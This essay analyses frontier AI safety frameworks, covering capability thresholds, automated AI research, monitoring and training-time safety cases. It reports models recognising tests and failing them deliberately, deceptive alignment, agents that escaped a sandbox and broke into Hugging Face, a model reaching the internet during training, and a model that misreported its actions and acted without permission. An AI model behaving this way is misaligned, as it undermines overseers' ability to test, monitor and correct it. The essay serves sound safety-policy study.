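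A developer can define a capability threshold before it has matching safeguards. OpenAI defined Critical before it had a standard for the safeguards, and promised to halt development at that level until it had one.

A company that doesn't want to stop may avoid writing that kind of threshold, and this reluctance can be hard to tell from a real difficulty with definitions. Anthropic ended its lists for future levels in the same revision that ended its unconditional promise to stop. It had a genuine technical reason for ending the lists, but that reason explains only why the required safeguards became vaguer and doesn't justify a vague threshold.

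### Models that recognise a test

A test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect it and deliberately fail. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always meet its standard for misaligned systems, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's August Risk Report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

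A small example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Say that a developer thinks there is a probability p that a model has a dangerous ability. Models without the ability always fail the test, and a share f of models with it also fail. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability is

p × f ÷ (p × f + 1 − p).

If the probability that a model is capable is 20 percent before the test, and only 10 percent of capable models fail, a failed test lowers that probability to 2.4 percent. If half of capable models would recognise the test and fail deliberately, and the other half would still fail 10 percent of the time, then 55 percent of capable models would fail. A failed test would then lower the probability only to about 12 percent. If every capable model would fail deliberately, the probability would stay at 20 percent.

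The problem is worst for thresholds that concern deception, because a model that reaches one may be able to hide it. Google DeepMind has changed its approach to these thresholds several times. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others (Google DeepMind, 2025). The critical capability levels (CCLs) for this risk concerned instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out intermediate steps towards a goal, which could include hiding from a monitor.

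When the company published version 3.0 in September 2025, it called those levels an "exploratory approach", according to passages from its announcement quoted by AI for Less Suffering. It also added further protocols for models that reach its AI research CCLs and extended them to large-scale internal use. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged the two subjects, according to the essay *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Stealth and situational awareness became a TCL, and the severe version of the danger now falls under the AI research CCLs.

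This ranking of harms is sensible, since a model that can evade basic oversight may have little chance to do severe damage until someone gives it important work. But stealth also affects the evidence for every other threshold. Once a model reaches this TCL, Google DeepMind has less reason to trust a test that places it below a CCL for weapons or cyberattacks. The TCL's "cannot rule out" wording only partly addresses this because it doesn't apply to the weapons and cyber thresholds.

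### Sixteen months from wording to decision

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the best test so far of defining a capability level in advance. OpenAI published the current wording in April 2025 and declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached the threshold. The table compares the important phrases in the definition with OpenAI's evidence.

| Phrase in the threshold | Evidence from Astra | Question left to judgement |
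|---|---|---|
| "Functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks that used unknown flaws | Almost none, since an exploit either works or doesn't |
| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | Success against a browser and an operating system | How many systems count as many |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts supervised but offered no ideas | Whether asking Astra to adapt its browser attack counts as intervention |
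| "Novel strategies" | New chains of flaws | How new a strategy must be |
| "Only a high level desired goal" | A goal, standard tools and the browser's source code | How much help the materials gave |

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra qualified by writing exploits for unknown flaws, by carrying out a new kind of attack, or both. It bases its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. It also describes the threshold more loosely than the framework does, replacing "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". The looser wording fits the browser experiment better.

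The definition required OpenAI to look for attacks on real, well-protected systems, so a perfect benchmark score wasn't enough. This also made the most important evidence easy to recognise, because experts could watch an exploit run. But the definition doesn't specify whether success against two systems is enough, so the decision still depended on judgement.

A more exact threshold might have led to a worse decision. If OpenAI had required successful attacks on ten hardened systems, it could have said on 1 September that Astra was still below Critical, although the model could already do much of what the company feared. The vague word "many" allowed OpenAI to act on less evidence. But this was a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Without a recent incident, OpenAI could just as easily have used the same word to justify waiting.

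A numerical threshold would also have been practical to test. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours. Ten attacks of that length, one after another, would take about 17 days, less than the 25 days between OpenAI saying that it couldn't rule out Critical and declaring that Astra had reached it. Experts would need more time to prepare the targets and check the results, but Astra could save time by attacking several systems at once.

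The threshold held up fairly well, but the level's standard for safeguards, which OpenAI had left blank, failed. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in August that its framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company could still use its Critical definition for cybersecurity that month. But cybersecurity is a favourable case, because people have written exploits for decades, testers can see whether one works, and new flaws provide fresh tests. All of this is less true of a new pathogen or a model that hides its aims.

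### The case for drawing rough lines early

The main argument for early definitions is that a vague threshold can't bind the company that wrote it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify its standard of assurance. A threshold that depends on words such as "significant" has the same problem. If executives decide what the word means when a finished model is ready for release, they know exactly how each interpretation would affect that release. Two years earlier they don't know this, so they have less reason to choose a convenient interpretation.

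An early threshold can be useful even if it is inaccurate. In the invented weapons example, the company's limit of 100 added deaths a year corresponded to an 11 percent chance that a novice would complete the laboratory work. If the company had guessed early and set the threshold at 15 percent, a model just below it would add 140 deaths a year. If the company had written only "significant help", it might later decide that anything up to 30 percent was acceptable, which would allow 290 added deaths a year. An early guess of 5 percent would be too strict and trigger safeguards at 40 added deaths, but the company could correct it without anyone being hurt.

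Anthropic's history supports this view. It replaced its autonomous replication threshold after 13 months and explained why. It replaced its first wording for novel weapons under version 3.0 after three months, with a definition that is more precise about the attacker, the task and the baseline. Having a rough definition to criticise probably helped the company write a better one. Anthropic also hopes its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time", which is easier if it has something specific to start from.

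Those who prefer to judge capabilities later can reply that a company may revise an early threshold for the wrong reasons. Eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed its definition of the insiders that the level had to stop. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the board must approve a change, but Anthropic may publish it on the day it takes effect. Google DeepMind announced its new TCLs in a note added to its September 2025 post, without a separate press release. Early thresholds would bind a company better if it could tighten them at any time but loosen them only for models it hadn't yet begun to train.

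With such a rule, some of the difficulties are no reason to delay setting thresholds. A company can define an ability now and choose the test later, so it doesn't matter that tests go out of date. Abilities that arrive separately need separate thresholds, which all three companies already use. A company can also set a threshold before it has the safeguards, as long as it is prepared to stop there. If it isn't, it should give that as its reason instead of saying that the threshold is hard to define.

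Setting a rough threshold and correcting it later is only a partial solution for harms without a precedent. A company can revise the threshold after a near miss or a better analysis, as Anthropic did with novel weapons, but the first sign that it was too high could be a pandemic. This is a reason to set the threshold low and revise it often. Having no threshold would give the company even less warning.

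Defining a threshold precisely in advance helps least when models can recognise tests, because the developer may not be able to trust the results. Publishing the exact test years ahead could make it easier for a model to recognise. The developer needs other evidence, such as how the model behaves in ordinary use, and a rule that it will strengthen safeguards when in doubt. It may also have to rely on forecasts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic decided, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

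## Defining the threshold for automated AI research

A model that can do the work of AI researchers is indirectly dangerous because it could bring other dangerous abilities sooner, before a developer has prepared for them. Anthropic gives this as a reason for testing models' ability to do AI research in particular, since faster AI progress could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly".

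Suppose a developer expects its models to reach the next biological threshold in 18 months and needs 12 months to build the safeguards. If AI progress doubles in speed, the models reach the threshold in nine months and the safeguards are three months late. At five times the normal speed, the safeguards are more than eight months late.

Faster research could speed up the safeguards too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects automated research to strengthen alignment work and the defence of critical infrastructure. That is plausible for software safeguards such as classifiers, but a better model can't do much to shorten the time it takes to vet staff, rebuild data centres and pass laws.

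In April 2025, OpenAI moved self-improvement out of model autonomy and into its own category because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo. It warns that at the Critical level, new abilities could appear so quickly that OpenAI would miss the risks under its current oversight, including risks to human control of the system.

Anthropic warns that by the time models reach this threshold, they might do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments and might also be good at deception. It therefore recommends that analysts consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. It also recommends controls on insiders that restrict even the chief executive, because an employee with unrestricted access to such a model could do catastrophic harm.

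As written, Anthropic's threshold covers AI and any other field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it considers easier to measure and closer to its models' strengths. A model that sped up weapons development but not AI research could therefore fit the general description without meeting either condition that Anthropic checks.

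### How the three companies define it

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google's. Anthropic has one threshold, which its models can reach in either of two ways.

| Level | What must happen | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost | Its own research staff |
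| Anthropic, doubling | The company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase | The pace it would expect without significant AI help, and the fastest sustained pace before such help |
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
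| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it causes a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time", sustainably for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster | "Historical rates" |
| Google, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Google's own teams |

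Anthropic's replacement condition allows a higher cost than Google's automation level. A model that could do all the research at four times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google's. Anthropic's version gives an earlier warning, which seems right, because a developer in a hurry might pay four times as much for researchers it can copy. Google's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean every team, or replacing a single small team could be enough.

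OpenAI's framework equates its Critical level with fully automated AI research, but then defines that level as either a superhuman agent or a fivefold speed-up in research. Thousands of copies of a merely competent AI researcher might do all of the work without being superhuman. OpenAI would then have to wait and see whether they sped up research fivefold before it could rate the model Critical.

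AI could advance a long way during that wait. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator", and its example is a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks, which implies a normal time of 20 weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have produced about three new generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before this indicator triggered the halt in development that OpenAI promises at Critical. The superhuman agent is supposed to give the earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" or name a test for it.

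Models reach the High level much sooner than Critical, and OpenAI requires only its High security controls at that point. OpenAI treats reaching High as a signal that it should already have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need for Critical.

A model reaches Google's acceleration level only after people have used it and AI progress has become faster, not when it merely could speed up research. Google can use its own records as evidence because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. With weapons, by contrast, attackers may try harder than testers did to draw out a model's abilities. Relying on internal records gives Google better evidence but makes the level harder for outsiders to assess, since they can't see most of those records.

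If Google counts recent years as history, its baseline of "historical rates" could also rise over time, like Amazon's baseline of existing tools. OpenAI avoids this by always using 2024 as its baseline, and Anthropic by using a period before AI contributed much.

### What a doubled pace means in numbers

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. If each year developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold in a year rather than 18-fold.

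In general, progress at k times the normal rate gives

yearly growth = 9ᵏ.

OpenAI's fivefold rate can be expressed on the same scale. In the last column of the table, computing power is assumed to keep growing threefold a year, so all the extra progress has to come from algorithms.

| Rate of progress | Growth in a year | Time for a fourfold rise | Years of normal algorithmic progress needed in one year |
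|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9x | 7.6 months | 1 |
| Double | 81x | 3.8 months | 3 |
| Five times | About 59,000x | 1.5 months | 9 |

The 59,000 is less solid than it looks, because comparing the two companies this way requires several assumptions:

- OpenAI's progress in 2024 matched the 9x a year in Anthropic's example, which Anthropic doesn't present as a measurement.
- Every generation of models takes the same multiplication of effective compute, and equal multiplications bring equal gains in ability.
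- The faster pace lasts a full year. OpenAI requires only several months, and three months at five times the normal rate would bring about 16-fold growth.

Even so, the two thresholds are far apart. If automation tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's doubling condition but not OpenAI's fivefold one. The third column shows why even a doubling matters for testing. Anthropic used to reassess its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute and allowed about a month for the work. At five times the normal rate of progress, the next assessment would be due about two weeks after the last one finished.

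The final column shows that doubling the total rate is harder than it sounds. AI researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chip factories. If the supply of computing power doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year to double the total rate, which normally takes three years.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling progress. For example, if algorithmic progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, and rises with the square root of each, doubling the researchers' output speeds up algorithmic progress by 41 percent. With the growth of computing power unchanged, total progress speeds up by only about 21 percent, and yearly growth rises from 9x to 14x. To double the pace of total progress, the researchers would have to get nine times as much done.

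The square root is assumed for illustration, and the true returns to added labor could be higher or lower. But it shows how OpenAI could reach High, which is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher an extra engineer, while Anthropic's doubling condition was still far from being met.

### Five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic added this threshold in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since.

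| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing the research staff, or double the pace expected without significant AI help |
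| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing the research staff, or double both that pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped significantly |

Version 2.1 quantified the acceleration. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power had grown 4.2x a year, algorithms had improved 2.8x a year, and improvements made after the main training run had added another 3x a year. Multiplied together, these gave about 35x a year. Over two years that comes to about 1,200x, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x.

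The earlier 1,000x figure and the 81x in the current policy both describe a doubling of the rate of progress, but from different baselines, so the drop doesn't mean that Anthropic loosened the threshold. The baseline still matters a great deal, because a year of 100-fold growth would meet the 81x threshold but not the 1,000x one, and version 3.4 gives its baseline of 9x a year only as an illustration. Anthropic also now refers to "aggregate capabilities" instead of effective compute, without saying how it will measure them.

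At first, Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that could do them needed a direct assessment, which was much harder. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found the entry-level researcher threshold hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later.

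Other safeguards partly made up for the change. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 added a separate threshold for models with the opportunity to commit sabotage. But the change removed a threshold that came well before a dramatic acceleration, at a time when Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below that threshold. Anthropic wrote in the same version that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds.

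Readers soon found that version 3.0's wording could mean either doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Under the square-root assumption, the two readings differ by a factor of more than four in how much researchers must get done. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress and added the replacement condition. The company described the update as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this definition in the changelog.

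The July revision made the doubling condition harder to satisfy in two ways. Progress must now be twice as fast as in the past, as well as twice as fast as it would be without AI. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### When AI speeds up research and progress stays flat

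In a hypothetical version of the case that prompted the July change, AI progress has run at 9x a year for several generations of models. Then chips become scarce and good ideas get harder to find. The pace would fall to 3x without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9x.

The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because 9 is 3 squared. This would count as a doubling under version 3.1, which compared the pace only with a world without AI help, but not under version 3.4, because 9x is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the trend will probably continue rather than accelerate if the slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

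This is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose. If progress hasn't sped up, the next dangerous ability won't arrive sooner than the company's safety teams had planned for. But the slowdown might end. If new data centres opened and the pace without AI returned to 9x, tools that still doubled that pace would produce 81x. The company would go from an ordinary year to one past the threshold even though its models had become no better at research. A lower threshold for this situation, with lighter safeguards, would give some warning.

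It's also hard to know whether a company is in this situation, because nobody can observe the 3x pace it would have had without AI. Anthropic can ask employees how much slower they would be without Claude, or compare projects that use AI with projects that don't, but both methods measure productivity and would miss shared limits such as the supply of chips. Small errors in the estimate also matter. If the pace without AI would have been 5x instead of 3x, the tools made progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

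The July revision partly solves this problem. When progress would otherwise be slowing down, a comparison with the historical pace determines whether the threshold is met, and Anthropic can at least observe that pace. It still has to decide when AI help became "significant", because the historical pace must be measured over at least three generations of models before that point.

The unobservable comparison matters again when progress would have sped up anyway. If effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, but extra spending on chips would have produced 27-fold growth without any AI help, then AI made progress only a third faster and the doubling condition fails. This may be the more common case, because developers are spending so heavily on data centres. The wider public might reasonably not care about the distinction, since 81-fold growth leaves safety teams just as little time whether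 it comes from chips or from automated researchers. Anthropic does care, because developers will eventually run out of money to buy more chips, while automated research could speed up further research.

### Evidence that the threshold is close

According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August 2026. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which could therefore reflect the models' blind spots. The share is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. If 26 percent of the work took no human time, the staff could get about 35 percent more done, which is far from double even before accounting for limits on computing power. The gain could be larger if Claude also improves the work that people still lead.

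OpenAI claimed in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. The system may be progress towards High, but that level depends on how much every researcher gains compared with 2024, which a list of tasks the system can finish doesn't measure.

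The best outside check so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and much unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, though METR says it describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

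Anthropic had made the doubling condition stricter on 8 July, a week before the date METR considered. It explained the change publicly, and four months later it announced that it had reached the threshold. Both facts count against any suspicion, based on the timing, that Anthropic was trying to stay below the threshold.

The announcement came in an amendment to the company's prospectus, the document it files for investors before selling shares. Zinner reports that an earlier amendment had said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company said it had reached the threshold, based on its forecasts and overall pace rather than its existing models' performance. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, puts the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

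Zinner thinks both statements can be true, and the wording of version 3.4 supports that. The doubling condition applies when Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubled rate, and it concerns the pace of the field more than the skill of any one model. Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, which would come only after the faster progress had already happened, as with OpenAI's lagging indicator.

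But the announcement exposes a gap in the policy. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on whether it has, or is about to have, a model past this threshold. If the company has reached the threshold but its newest model hasn't, it's unclear which model the promises cover. A forecast is also hard to check afterwards. If progress doesn't double, Anthropic may have been wrong, or its decision in late November to slow down may have helped prevent the doubling.

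OpenAI has made no comparable announcement about Critical. Business Today quotes its September statement that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". This is consistent with OpenAI being below Critical but does not show whether it has reached High. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement. He favours combining stronger oversight with coordinated slowdowns when developers need time to build confidence in their safety measures.

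OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first main goal. If that researcher were superhuman, it would count as Critical under version 2 of OpenAI's framework and trigger the promised halt. Because OpenAI's research plan leads towards that halt, there is good reason to write the missing standard beforehand.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI also wants developers to agree on common measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and on rules for human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. One candidate measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has published how its perplexity scores changed over time and proposes using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a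 model reaches a threshold.

If companies measured their models' perplexity on the same text, outsiders could see whether progress had sped up without relying on each company's choice of baseline. They still couldn't see why, because the score is the same whether people, extra chips or automated researchers produced the improvement. A company would need separate evidence of AI's contribution, and could get some by running a few randomly chosen research projects without AI help and publishing how much longer they took.

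## Triggers other than dangerous capabilities

Most of the thresholds above are based on the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. But in 2026, OpenAI stopped or held back work on its models at least six times, and only the August halt to some of the work on Astra followed from a capability level alone.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
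|---|---|---|
| By July | Employees' use of a new model that works on long tasks | Incidents in which the model worked around its restrictions |
| July | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The breach of Hugging Face |
| By 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The breach, and early evidence of Astra's cyber ability |
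| 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | A possible Critical rating in cybersecurity |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training got onto the internet |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on alignment tests |

### What the July breach exposed

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test. They ran on an unreleased model other than Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in, according to METR's figures in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

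Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor its Frontier Governance Framework clearly covered tests of a model. Apart from security controls, the Preparedness Framework's safeguards for High capability applied only to release and large-scale internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

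Monitoring had the same gap. OpenAI had focused it on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not extended it to everything that used tools. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI already knew what to look for, but 30 hours is still a wide margin.

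A higher capability rating might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had already classed earlier systems as High in cybersecurity (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*), and since December 2025 it had planned as though each new model could reach that level. The condition in its commitment had therefore probably been met, but the required safeguards didn't include monitoring a test.

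A more basic problem with relying on capability here is that developers rate a model after testing it, so a threshold that depends on the result can't protect the test itself. This is safe enough in a biology test, because an answer about a pathogen does nothing until somebody acts on it. But in a hacking test the model itself acts, and it can do damage before anyone has seen the result. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in October, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

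### What OpenAI did next

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one, with safeguards that cover training as well as deployment and account for the environment a model works in. It told reporters that the changes were part of a broader tightening, not only a reaction to the breach.

By then, a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to safer environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams couldn't proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

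On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI still paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found, then resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

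During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

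A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as in the definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. OpenAI's guidelines apply that idea to training and set out what the argument should cover:

- Alignment: developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should set limits on how often it may recognise a test before the run has to stop.
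- Containment: they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model from the run itself.
- Monitoring: a live system should alert a person and pause the run automatically before harm occurs, and developers should store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

Those details come from The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines also call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* would add the board and some of the technical staff to those approvers, so that one layer of management doesn't hold every veto. Zvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but doubts that completing every item would show that training a sufficiently advanced model was safe. The doubt is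 reasonable, because a list of safeguards covers only the failures someone has anticipated.

At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

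This is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of how it behaved, but it's less clear that OpenAI was applying a safety rule. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the decision was made in the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A company already has a business reason to withhold a model that customers would dislike, so it needs a framework for models that customers would love but that sometimes deceive them.

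OpenAI now holds safety reviews before employees, and then the public, can use a model, and on 18 November it described the safeguards around those reviews. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring and allows no live internet access. The models employees use can reach the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so alignment and live monitoring matter more at that stage. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

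OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by the beginning of December 2026. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the Preparedness Framework as the one in use and mentioned no new version. OpenAI's practice is therefore well ahead of its policy. That is better than the reverse, but the new reviews are described only in blog posts, which give little detail about who must approve what. The November post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a weaker role than the group has under version 2.

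### Behaviour, access, incidents and training stages

OpenAI's responses used four triggers that don't depend on a dangerous ability. The table compares them with a capability threshold.

| Trigger | What sets it off | OpenAI's example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do something that could contribute to severe harm | The August halt to some Astra work | The company learns of the ability only after testing |
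| Observed behaviour | A model deceives people, exceeds its instructions or evades oversight | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Access | People are about to connect a model to sensitive systems, the internet or customers | The reviews described in November | A model may get access that nobody meant to give it |
| Incident | A model does something unauthorised, harmful or not | The September pause | It comes after the event, and a company that doesn't look finds nothing |
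| Training stage | A company is about to start or continue a run | Safety cases for reinforcement learning | It needs a standard for passing, and it burdens harmless runs too |

Capability is still the natural trigger for safeguards against misuse, because a model can't help a customer do something dangerous if it lacks the ability. It works less well as a trigger for safeguards against harm that a model causes by its own actions. Capability largely determines how much damage the model could do, but its behaviour and what it has access to have more influence on whether it does any.

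A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difference:

break-ins per run = tasks × share of tasks with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose that a training run has a million tasks, the model tries to break out in 1 task out of 100,000, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The company should expect 0.1 breakouts per run, or one every ten runs. If the next model is no more capable but makes attempts five times as often, the company should expect one every two runs, but a capability threshold would treat the two models alike.

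Behaviour is hard to measure at such low rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model makes an attempt in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 tasks with no attempts, and even that result would mean little if the model recognised the tests. Another problem is that OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, a baseline that can drift in the same way as Amazon's "existing tools". A fixed limit on deception would prevent this drift.

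Access is the easiest of these triggers to apply, because engineers know when they are about to connect a model to something. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems already depends partly on it. But the model in the September incident reached the internet without anyone connecting it, so a company also has to check what its models can reach in practice. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

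Incidents are convincing evidence because they happen in real conditions and don't depend on anyone's threat model. They are also a good source of tests. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI based new evaluations on them and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable by itself.

An incident trigger can penalise companies with thorough monitoring, because they find more incidents and have to pause more often than companies with poor monitoring. OpenAI partly separated finding incidents from being penalised for them on 16 September, when it published six reports of AI misbehaviour and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. An incident needn't have caused harm to qualify for disclosure, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Disclosure is a sensible response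 to a minor case, and a framework could reserve pauses for incidents that monitoring missed or caught too late. Zvi wants the safety-case guidelines to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That seems right, because the company can learn as much about the model's behaviour from a blocked attempt as from a successful one.

A stage trigger has the advantage that nobody has to decide first whether a model is dangerous. The company must make its argument before the work continues, and inconclusive evidence counts against going ahead. The trigger's usefulness depends on how the company defines the stages. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so, read strictly, they would have missed the July test as well. The research stage in the November post includes testing, so it would cover such a test.

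These triggers work best together. A company could require a basic safety case before every frontier training run, require a more thorough one when the model's abilities or access increase, and stop when it sees deception or a serious incident. As with capability thresholds, the hard part is deciding in advance how much deception, or how serious an incident, should trigger a stop.

### A limit on general capability

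On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. It also calls for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds.

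Altman and Brockman want such limits even for a perfectly aligned model, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. Under their proposal, a developer might have to stop even if its model had no known dangerous ability, had behaved well and had caused no incident.

They would measure general capability partly by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average, over a test text, of

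−ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

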